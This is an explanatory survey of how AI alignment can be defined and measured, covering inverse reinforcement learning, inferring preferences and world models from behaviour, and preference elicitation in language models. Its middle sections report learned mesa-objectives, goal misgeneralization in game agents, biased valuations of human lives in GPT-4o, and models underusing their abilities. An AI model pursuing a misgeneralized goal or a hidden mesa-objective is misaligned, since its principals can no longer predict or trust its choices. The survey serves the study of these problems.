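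Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from data, but if a person's beliefs are wrong, they will attribute her mistakes to her preferences. The opposite approach is to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers wanted to win the game and inferred their beliefs about where to aim. That assumption is reasonable in tennis, but this approach can't be used to find out what someone's goal is.

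Even if the observer knows Ana's beliefs and discount factor, potential shaping can change her rewards without changing her behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents who choose noisily in this way, the only other ambiguity concerns situations the agent never reaches.

This ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Ana's original rewards for visiting her client were −1 for setting out and 2 for each further day there, while the shaped rewards were 1 for setting out and −4 for coming home. She goes to the client and stays there under either set. Suppose a rail strike then begins, and anyone who sets out gets no further than the station. Ana would stay at home under the original rewards, but under the shaped rewards she would go to the station every morning because setting out still earns her 1.

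An observer can exclude the shaped rewards by assuming that one action in each place has a known reward, for example that staying at home and coming home are both worth 0. But if coming home is worth −4 to Ana, the observer will infer wrong rewards that still fit her past behaviour perfectly, and will mispredict what she does during the strike.

Watching Ana during the strike would answer the question. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines an agent's rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. But someone has to create the second environment or wait for it, and the observer must still assume that Ana knows about the strike and that it hasn't changed what she wants.

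The observer's model must also include everything that affects her choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model omits. If Ana never books early flights because no bus reaches the airport in time, an observer who ignores buses will conclude that she hates early mornings.

### Small mistakes in the assumptions

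One might hope that assumptions which are nearly right give rewards that are nearly right. Skalse and Abate show that this can fail badly.

Suppose Ana's true discount factor is 0.5, but the observer thinks it is 0.6. She again goes to the client and stays. The observer explains this with rewards of −7 for setting out, 6 for each further day there, 10 for coming home and 0 for staying at home. These rewards fit her behaviour at 0.6, because going and staying is worth −7 + 9 = 2 and no other plan is worth more. But an assistant that adopts these rewards and plans with the correct factor values the trip at −7 + 6 = −1, so it keeps her at home.

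The observer has in effect added a large amount of shaping, which is harmless at a discount factor of 0.6 but not at 0.5. With a smaller error in the discount factor, a larger amount of shaping can make the inferred reward just as wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error, the usual models of behaviour can't guarantee that the halved STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead. Small errors in measuring the policy can also make the inferred reward very wrong, since very different reward functions can produce nearly identical policies.

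These are worst cases. The observer could have explained Ana's trips with her actual rewards, which are smaller and fit equally well. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still in the set. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors and a better model reduced them.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be useful without identifying people's real reasons. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used it to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, improving the quality of its routes by 16–24%. A route planner only has to suggest roads people like, whereas an assistant that has to act for Ana in a strike must infer her reasons correctly.

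### Goals without rationality

So far the observer has known roughly how Ana turns her goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer this too. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

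Any reward function can explain any policy π when paired with a planner that returns π whatever the reward. Suppose Ana books the flight when the probability of a storm is 0.2. When it is 0.5, she books the train during the day but the flight late at night. Below are five explanations of her choices, each with the bookings an assistant would make if it competently pursued the goal in that explanation.

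| What Ana wants | How she plans | Assistant's booking by day, storm probability 0.2 | Assistant's booking at night, storm probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good trips, by her usual utilities | well, but carelessly at night | flight | train |
| Bad trips, by the negative of those utilities | the reverse of the planner above | train | flight |
| Nothing | by fixed habit | either | either |
| To make exactly the bookings she makes | she picks what she wants most | flight | flight |
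| To avoid exactly the bookings she makes | she picks what she wants least | train | train |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains Ana's policy contains enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The last three explanations need little more than the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest available. The second needs only two more minus signs than the first, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish good trips from bad ones. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't help.

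The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express a minus sign or a fixed habit briefly.

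Observing Ana in more environments wouldn't help, because the observer in this argument already knows what she would do in every situation. Even so, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function fits all the evidence and makes the policy's value loss at least half the largest possible.

The choice between these explanations doesn't matter for predicting Ana's behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares them to two theories that always make the same predictions, so we can use either. But an assistant that acts on the wrong explanation of what Ana wants may book her the worst available trip.

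Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. But the observer can't tell from any amount of behavioural data whether the assumptions are right. The assumptions also vary between people, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Still, few people would dispute the assumption that Ana doesn't consistently choose what she likes least, and it is enough to exclude the second and fifth explanations.

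### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

In practice nobody knows an agent's whole policy, and evaluators most want to predict its behaviour in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer could do this in favourable conditions. The observer knows the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and sees the results of every decision in training. The agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises expected utility in that model. The model is *grounded*, meaning it gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the training environment. Only the rest of the model is unknown to the observer.

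An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer must find an alternative that the agent would prefer under every model that fits the data.

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can observe. The AI is then deployed to patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers in training, and who would recover with the second drug according to two models the AI might have.

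| Type | Usual level | A, in training | B, in training | A with the drug, model 1 | B with the drug, model 1 | A with the drug, model 2 | B with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
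| **Recover** | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The two models agree about everything in training, but an AI with model 1 gives the new patients B and an AI with model 2 gives them A.

We can also work out how far the AI's preference could go in each direction. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who were at level 1 already. They make up 40% of patients, and B cures both types while A cures one, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. The AI may believe anything about the other 60%, so they can add or subtract up to 0.6. B's expected utility minus A's is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the preference gap in each direction. In general, if the intervention sets Z to z and Y = 1 means recovery, the gap in favour of decision d over decision d* is at least

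P(Z = z, Y = 1 under d) + P(Z = z, Y = 0 under d*) − 1

For B over A this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and for A over B it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these values were positive, so here the observer can't rule out either.

The first theorem extends this to agents that see some information before deciding. Prediction works best when the new situation was already common in training. If 80% of patients had been at level 1, and B had cured half of them while A cured none, those patients would have given B an advantage of 0.4 in the overall cure rate. The other 20% could have reduced that advantage by at most 0.2, so the AI would certainly have chosen B.

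### What would make prediction possible

Bellot and colleagues also consider changes that nobody can describe exactly. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, its past behaviour doesn't constrain its choice at all. Knowing how common each level will be can help, but it isn't enough in their example to predict whether the AI will prefer A or B. The share of patients at level 1 rises from 40% to 90%, and for those patients the lower bounds on the preference gap are about −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B. Because both bounds are negative, the AI could still prefer either option.

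Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible models, if the agent is grounded in each of them. Causal knowledge can narrow the range further. If nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, the patients already at level 1 would be representative of the rest. B cures all of the patients at level 1 and A cures half, so an AI that knew this would choose B. In the example, however, a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery. An observer who wrongly assumed otherwise would confidently predict that the AI would choose B, but an AI with model 2 would choose A.

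Relaxing the favourable conditions makes prediction harder. When the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the estimated bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. If it counts a recovered patient as a success at least 90% of the time, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value. This method therefore can't predict even a perfectly rational agent if the observer neither knows its goal nor can connect it to anything measurable.

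### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some of an agent's beliefs are about what would have happened under different circumstances. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's *fairness gap* for a decision as how much better or worse it believes a person would have done as a member of another group. If people in the person's actual group get an average utility of 0.7, the agent's behaviour is consistent with any gap from −0.7 to 0.3. Because this range always includes 0, behaviour can never show that an agent believes its decision is unfair. Nor can it show that the agent believes the decision is even close to fair, since the range always has a width of 1.

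Behaviour says more about harm, which they define as the expected utility lost by people who would have done better under a default decision. Suppose A is the default, and we know only that A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%. If B cures everyone whom A cures, it harms nobody. If it cures none of them, it harms 40%. The AI's estimate of harm must therefore be between 0 and 0.4. More generally, if the average utilities are m for the decision and m₀ for the default, the harm is at least m₀ − m (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of m₀ and 1 − m. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't match its definition: it gives a harm of 1 when both treatments cure everyone.)

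### Which definitions need more than behaviour

Value loss and Herrmann et al.'s score for delegating a known range of decisions need the least information about the agent. An evaluator can estimate both from a record of the agent's choices, but only for situations like those in the record. Carey and Everitt's definition of human control also concerns behaviour, but testing whether the agent obeys requires asking it to shut down.

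An evaluator can apply other definitions to behaviour only by making assumptions. To check objective matching, the evaluator has to make assumptions about how the agent plans and what it believes, and then vary its environment enough to rule out rewards that differ only by shaping. The known-utility definition also requires separating Ana's beliefs from her utilities, which policy alignment doesn't. The goal-directedness score requires an assumption about whether the agent is maximising or minimising a utility function, because the score is the same for the function and its negative.

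Intent alignment concerns what an agent is trying to do, and Ward and colleagues' definition of intention depends on what the agent believes its actions will cause. Two agents can have different goals and beliefs but make the same choices in every situation anyone has observed. Unless an evaluator can create a situation in which the agents would act differently, they can be told apart only by relying on assumptions or examining their internal workings.

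Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which an agent's internal workings reveal a goal that its behaviour does not. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her decision is the same either way, but if Alice is a computer program, we can tell which explanation is right by reading the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half.

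Reading the program answers the question only if its variables represent what their names suggest. A variable called "card estimate" could hold something else, and the variables inside a trained neural network have no names.

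## Applying the definitions to trained neural networks

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its *parameters*, which determine its output for each input. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes a utility function, probabilities or a causal diagram into the list. Applying the definitions therefore requires finding these in the trained network or showing that it behaves as if it had them.

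### The training reward and the learned goal

The reward a network was trained on need not be its utility function, because training uses the reward only to adjust the network's parameters. For example, if the reward were Ana's own utilities but every training trip had a storm probability of 0.2, the faithful and commissioned assistants would score equally well, and training wouldn't favour either.

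Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training may produce a network that itself searches for actions that do well by some standard. They call this standard the *mesa-objective* and the developers' standard the *base objective*. The two must favour similar behaviour in training but can differ elsewhere. A network may also have no mesa-objective, because something can serve a purpose without searching for ways to achieve it. Their example is a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in.

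In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that a network trained on reward will come to want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If an assistant is rewarded for booking a flight, the computations that led to the booking might reflect an interest in good trips, in low fares or simply in flights. Training would strengthen an interest in the reward itself only if the network already had one and acted on it. That could happen, but training on reward doesn't guarantee it.

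*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed the gap in small game-playing networks. One was the CoinRun system that ran past its coin to the end of the level. In another game, a system earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the system kept collecting keys it could not use. The researchers could recognise the wrong goal because they had designed the games to separate two candidate goals, but nobody has such a short list of candidates for a language model.

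### Preferences of language models

One can instead try to measure a network's utility function from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, and worked out how often a model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers so that

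P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below the number in brackets. If two means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The largest models had circular preferences over less than 1% of all triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the question allowed a free answer, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities fairly well from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

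Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, a direct application of objective matching. They report that this reduced political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data.

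The result for human lives depends heavily on the format of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries as the original study, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this wasn't an exact replication. But an agent that valued all lives equally wouldn't give up ten lives for one, so the two formats can't both be measuring GPT-4o's utility function. The forced choice may turn a faint bias into a ranking, and the neutral option may elicit an answer that developers trained the model to give.

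Khan and colleagues also gave five models an opinion survey. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the answer's full text, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the framing shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

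Averaging over formats, as Mazeika and colleagues do with the order of the options, can hide the fact that a model's answers depend on the format. For example, a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options.

### One ordering or several

A model might also have several sets of preferences and act on a different one each time. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to answer from any of these three orderings:

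| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | flight | train | coach |
| Comfort | train | coach | flight |
| Price | coach | flight | train |

The network will choose the flight over the train, the train over the coach, and the coach over the flight, each two times in three. Each ordering is consistent on its own, but together they produce a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a mixture of preference orderings predicts a model's choices better than a single ordering. Seven models with public parameters repeatedly compared jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The mixture often predicted new choices better. For the runaway car, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one.

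Their case against a single ordering is partly too strong. They test whether, when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. They hold that every model with one utility per item plus independent noise must pass. That is true if the noise has the same distribution for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues let the distribution differ between items. Suppose the flight has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while the train and the coach have means of 0.9 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The flight then beats the train 51% of the time and the train beats the coach almost always, but the flight beats the coach only 63% of the time. The model fails the test even though it has a single ordering.

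A circle of preferences is stronger evidence, because no version of the single-ordering model can produce one. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models, and Mazeika and colleagues also found more circles in smaller ones. For a model with circular preferences, there is no single function for objective matching to compare with Ana's, and on any one trip she gets whichever ordering the model draws.

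### From stated preferences to conduct

Even a stable set of answers may have little to do with what a model does in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won, and other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

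| What the prompt contained | What the researchers compared it with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| A role as a "world-class" writer or translator | A role as a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause that winning would fund | No cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when a prompt urged them to, but promising them an outcome they preferred didn't have this effect. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the promise to fund a harmful cause made their work worse. The finding also limits what we can conclude from the citizens' assembly, because a model whose stated preferences match the assembly's might still behave much as before.

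The results are somewhat different when choices have consequences for the model itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and all 20 had similar preferences. So models can have regular preferences among tasks, but that is much less than a utility function over everything that might happen to Ana.

### The argument from exploitation

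A common argument implies that this will change as AI systems become more capable. Suppose an assistant prefers the train to the flight, the flight to the coach and the coach to the train, and will pay €1 for each swap. It can start with a train ticket, pay for three swaps and end up with the same ticket and €3 less. The argument is that advanced AI will avoid being exploited like this, so its preferences will satisfy the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and it will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

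In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects every step of the argument. One of the theorem's conditions is that no outcome is so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that violates this condition might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. These choices may be strange, but they don't guarantee a loss, and nobody has found a series of trades that would.

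Bales also doubts that developers or market pressure would remove every exploitable preference. Exploitable preferences do no harm unless someone knows them and can offer the right trades. An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money to liars and to people with better information, so improving its knowledge of the world might be a better use of effort. Consistency also takes a lot of computation, because exact expected-utility calculations are intractable in detailed models. Many companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences as the three orderings did.

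His last objection matters most for defining alignment. Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. The assistant's three swaps do so if it values a flight most at ten o'clock and a train most at noon. Saying that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour until we restrict what its utility function can depend on, and to choose that restriction we must already know something about the system's goals.

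Bales thinks optimisation may push AI systems towards approximate consistency, especially in situations they meet often. The trend towards consistency Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models fits this weaker claim, at least for short questions with two answers. The trend gives no reason to expect the resulting utility function to match Ana's.

### World models

Definitions that use the agent's beliefs also need its probabilities. Some theorems imply that a sufficiently general agent must have some. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent whose value loss stays low under a wide range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof covers tasks where the agent's decision affects its utility but not the other variables that its utility depends on.

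*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to goals that take many steps. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the current state, and that any state can be reached from any other. The agent accepts goals as instructions, and for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success must be close to the best possible.

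The proof uses something like a series of bets. Say we want to know how often an assistant expects a train to be late. We let it choose between the goal that at most k of the next 100 trains are late and the goal that more than k are. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when k is about 30, it is acting as if trains are late 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers a full model of what each action leads to. The model is more accurate if the agent can handle longer goals and fails less often. An agent that needs to succeed only at goals one step away may contain no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully visible environments.

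These results provide a way to extract q from an agent, which is part of what the known-utility definition requires. But the agent "contains" a model only in the weak sense that somebody could calculate the model from the agent's policy. A giant lookup table with the right entries would contain a world model in this sense too. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that a network's policy depends on its activations, so the activations must encode the model. The theorem doesn't establish where in the activations the model is, or that the network uses it to choose actions. It also doesn't provide a way to translate the model's states into Ana's categories.

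The condition on the agent is also demanding. A language model that handles some goals very well but fails at similar ones doesn't meet it, and the probabilities that current models state aren't fully consistent. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports tests of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. The models rarely gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, with error rates between 0 and 10%. But when a question changed gradually in a way that should have moved the probability in one direction, their answers moved the other way in 28–33% of cases. The probabilities a model states may also differ from those it acts on.

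### The gap between beliefs and actions

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure beliefs, values and actions separately. They had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To estimate its beliefs, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the model's activations. To estimate its values, they used a form of inverse reinforcement learning. If q is the estimated belief, v(s, a) the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and a* the action the model chose, the *belief–action gap* is

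max over a of Σₛ q(s) · v(s, a) − Σₛ q(s) · v(s, a*)

This gap is value loss calculated with the agent's own estimated beliefs and values instead of the principal's. If an assistant with Ana's utilities booked the flight while its activations encoded a storm probability of 0.5, the gap would be 6 − 5 = 1.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model act at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. On positions the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's exact location 35% of the time before it reasoned and only 13% afterwards, so the improvement didn't come from a more accurate representation of the grid. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then moved into it.

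The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the estimates of the model's values were poor. They predicted 29% of the model's choices among four actions before reasoning and 45% after. Some of the gap may therefore reflect errors in these estimates rather than the model's failure to act on its values. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, and the second set's better fit to the model's choices would by itself tend to shrink the gap.

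Their experiments on the reasoning text don't depend on these estimates. In one, they took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision in which it had chosen a different action, and made it choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action it had chosen in the decision the reasoning came from, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for the prompt. This held whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

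In the other experiment, the researchers interrupted the model and inserted a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. The table shows how often the model then switched to that choice.

| Probability the model had been giving to its eventual action | Switched to the inserted action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

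A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred action only 9.6% of the time. The text therefore has a strong causal effect on the model's actions. But borrowed reasoning may contain a different account of the model's location as well as a different destination, so these experiments don't separate beliefs from goals.

### Measuring pursuit of a goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, or may have the ability but not fully use it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these two cases. They test a model on parts of a task and calculate how well it could do on the whole task if it fully used the abilities it showed. Its goal-directedness is the fraction of the gap between random performance and that level that it closes on the whole task. For example, suppose an assistant's results on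 separate searches for fares and connections imply that it could save Ana €80 a trip. If it saves her €60 when she gives it the whole job, and random booking would save nothing, it scores 0.75.

In tests of models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks, most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. These models are now well behind the best, so the scores are out of date.

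Researchers can in principle use MacDermott and colleagues' score to search for the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour. The score here assumes the goal that the experimenter assigned, which makes it much easier to apply to a language model but less useful for discovering motives. On trips with a storm probability of 0.2, the commissioned assistant would score 1 for pursuing Ana's utilities.

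*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps pursuing its goal when its surroundings change. The model did so when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when the goal required an intermediate step, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal could distract it. An observer who saw only the trials with those cues might attribute the wrong goal to the model.

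### What an intervention on activations can establish

Researchers can intervene on a network's activations while it runs, as well as on its situation. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in the commissioned assistant's activations that is present whenever a flight pays commission. At a storm probability of 0.5, the assistant used to book the flight, but after she removes the pattern, it books the train. This establishes that something in the edited activations affects the booking, which observation alone could not have shown.

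This doesn't show that the assistant wants the commission for itself. It might have planned to pass the money on to Ana, or it might believe that she likes the airlines that pay commission. The edit might also have changed its estimate of the weather. To test for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, the researcher would have to make the assistant believe that the train pays the same commission, without changing its other beliefs. In principle, an edit could do this more precisely than an extra sentence in the prompt, which may change what the model infers about other things. But the researcher would first have to know what the pattern represents, including in situations she hasn't checked.

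A failed edit is also hard to interpret, since the same information may be available elsewhere in the network. Okcu and colleagues could use activations from late in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to predict how firmly it had settled on an action. Yet when they added a pattern associated with a particular action, the model took that action only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as after a random edit of the same size. Replacing the activations for twelve whole tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with those from another decision redirected the model in at most 21% of cases. They conclude that being able to read information from a network doesn't imply being able to control the network through it, but note that the model may still use the information.

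Interventions on the prompt have a similar limit. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tested models on records containing the fact that should determine their action. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max chose correctly every time when they were given only that fact. When Jia replaced it with the corresponding fact from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong record 96% of the time. The record included a code for the action, so the model may have just been following an instruction, and Jia doesn't claim to have identified any mechanism inside the models.

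### Where the decision and the utility would go

A causal influence diagram requires us to mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. A language model produces one token at a time, so its decision might be each token, the whole reply, or an action the reply triggers, such as a booking. Okcu and colleagues showed why the choice isn't obvious by repeatedly interrupting gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and making it act. Its preferred action changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier. A diagram with a single decision at the end would leave out most of what determined the action.

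The utility is even harder to locate. After training, nothing needs to calculate the reward. A prompt may state a goal, but the next prompt may state a different one, so the same network could be Ana's faithful assistant in the morning and an airline's commissioned assistant in the afternoon.

We could treat a network that plays different roles as one agent whose utility depends on the prompt, or as a separate agent in each role. If utility can depend on the prompt in any way, some utility function fits whatever the network does. The definitions apply more naturally to separate agents, but a finding about one role may not hold for another. Even roles that should make no difference to the network's behavior sometimes do. When Khan and colleagues asked models to compare cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, the models' preferences changed for several of the traits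 tested.

This also complicates Kenton and colleagues' experiments. An evaluator can use the prompt to tell a language model about a change instead of retraining it, but the description may change the role the model plays as well as the facts it is given.

### As-if descriptions and explicit designs

One response is to use the definitions as descriptions of behaviour and report how accurate they are. Bellot and colleagues treat beliefs this way. They use a causal model to represent whatever guides an AI system's decisions, without claiming anything about how the system works inside.

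A stated error rate can then bound the principal's loss. Suppose a utility function equivalent to Ana's predicts 94% of an assistant's bookings, and she loses at most 10 from a bad booking. She then loses at most 0.6 per trip on average from the other 6%, provided the trips are like the ones tested. If all the errors occurred on stormy days, which made up 6% of the test, and a third of winter days are stormy, the bound in winter is 3.3. A change in the kind of task can be worse. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities were also about 94% accurate, but did not help predict which prompt would get better work from the models. So an as-if description needs a stated range of tasks as well as an error rate.

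The other response is to build systems whose utilities and world model are separate and can be inspected. Leike and colleagues do this for the utilities by learning the reward function separately. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining an explicit world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system's actions against both. Bellot and colleagues likewise see the limits on predicting agents from their behaviour as a reason to design world models deliberately.

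For Ana, this could mean a forecasting model, a table of her utilities and a short program that books the option with the highest expected utility. Objective matching could then be checked by reading the table. The forecasting model would be harder to check, since it would probably be a neural network with unnamed variables of its own. The program would also tend to book trips that the forecasts or the table overrated.

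*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows that developers are building explicit world models for language-model agents, though mainly to make the agents more capable. It trains a language model to predict how an agent's digital environment will respond to its actions, and explores both keeping this model separate from the agent and combining the two in one network. An inspector would have an obvious place to look for the explicit world model only if it were separate. Even then, an agent general enough to meet the conditions of Richens, Abel and colleagues' theorem would have another world model encoded in its own activations. An inspector who had approved the explicit model would still have to find out which of the two models the agent used to choose its actions.
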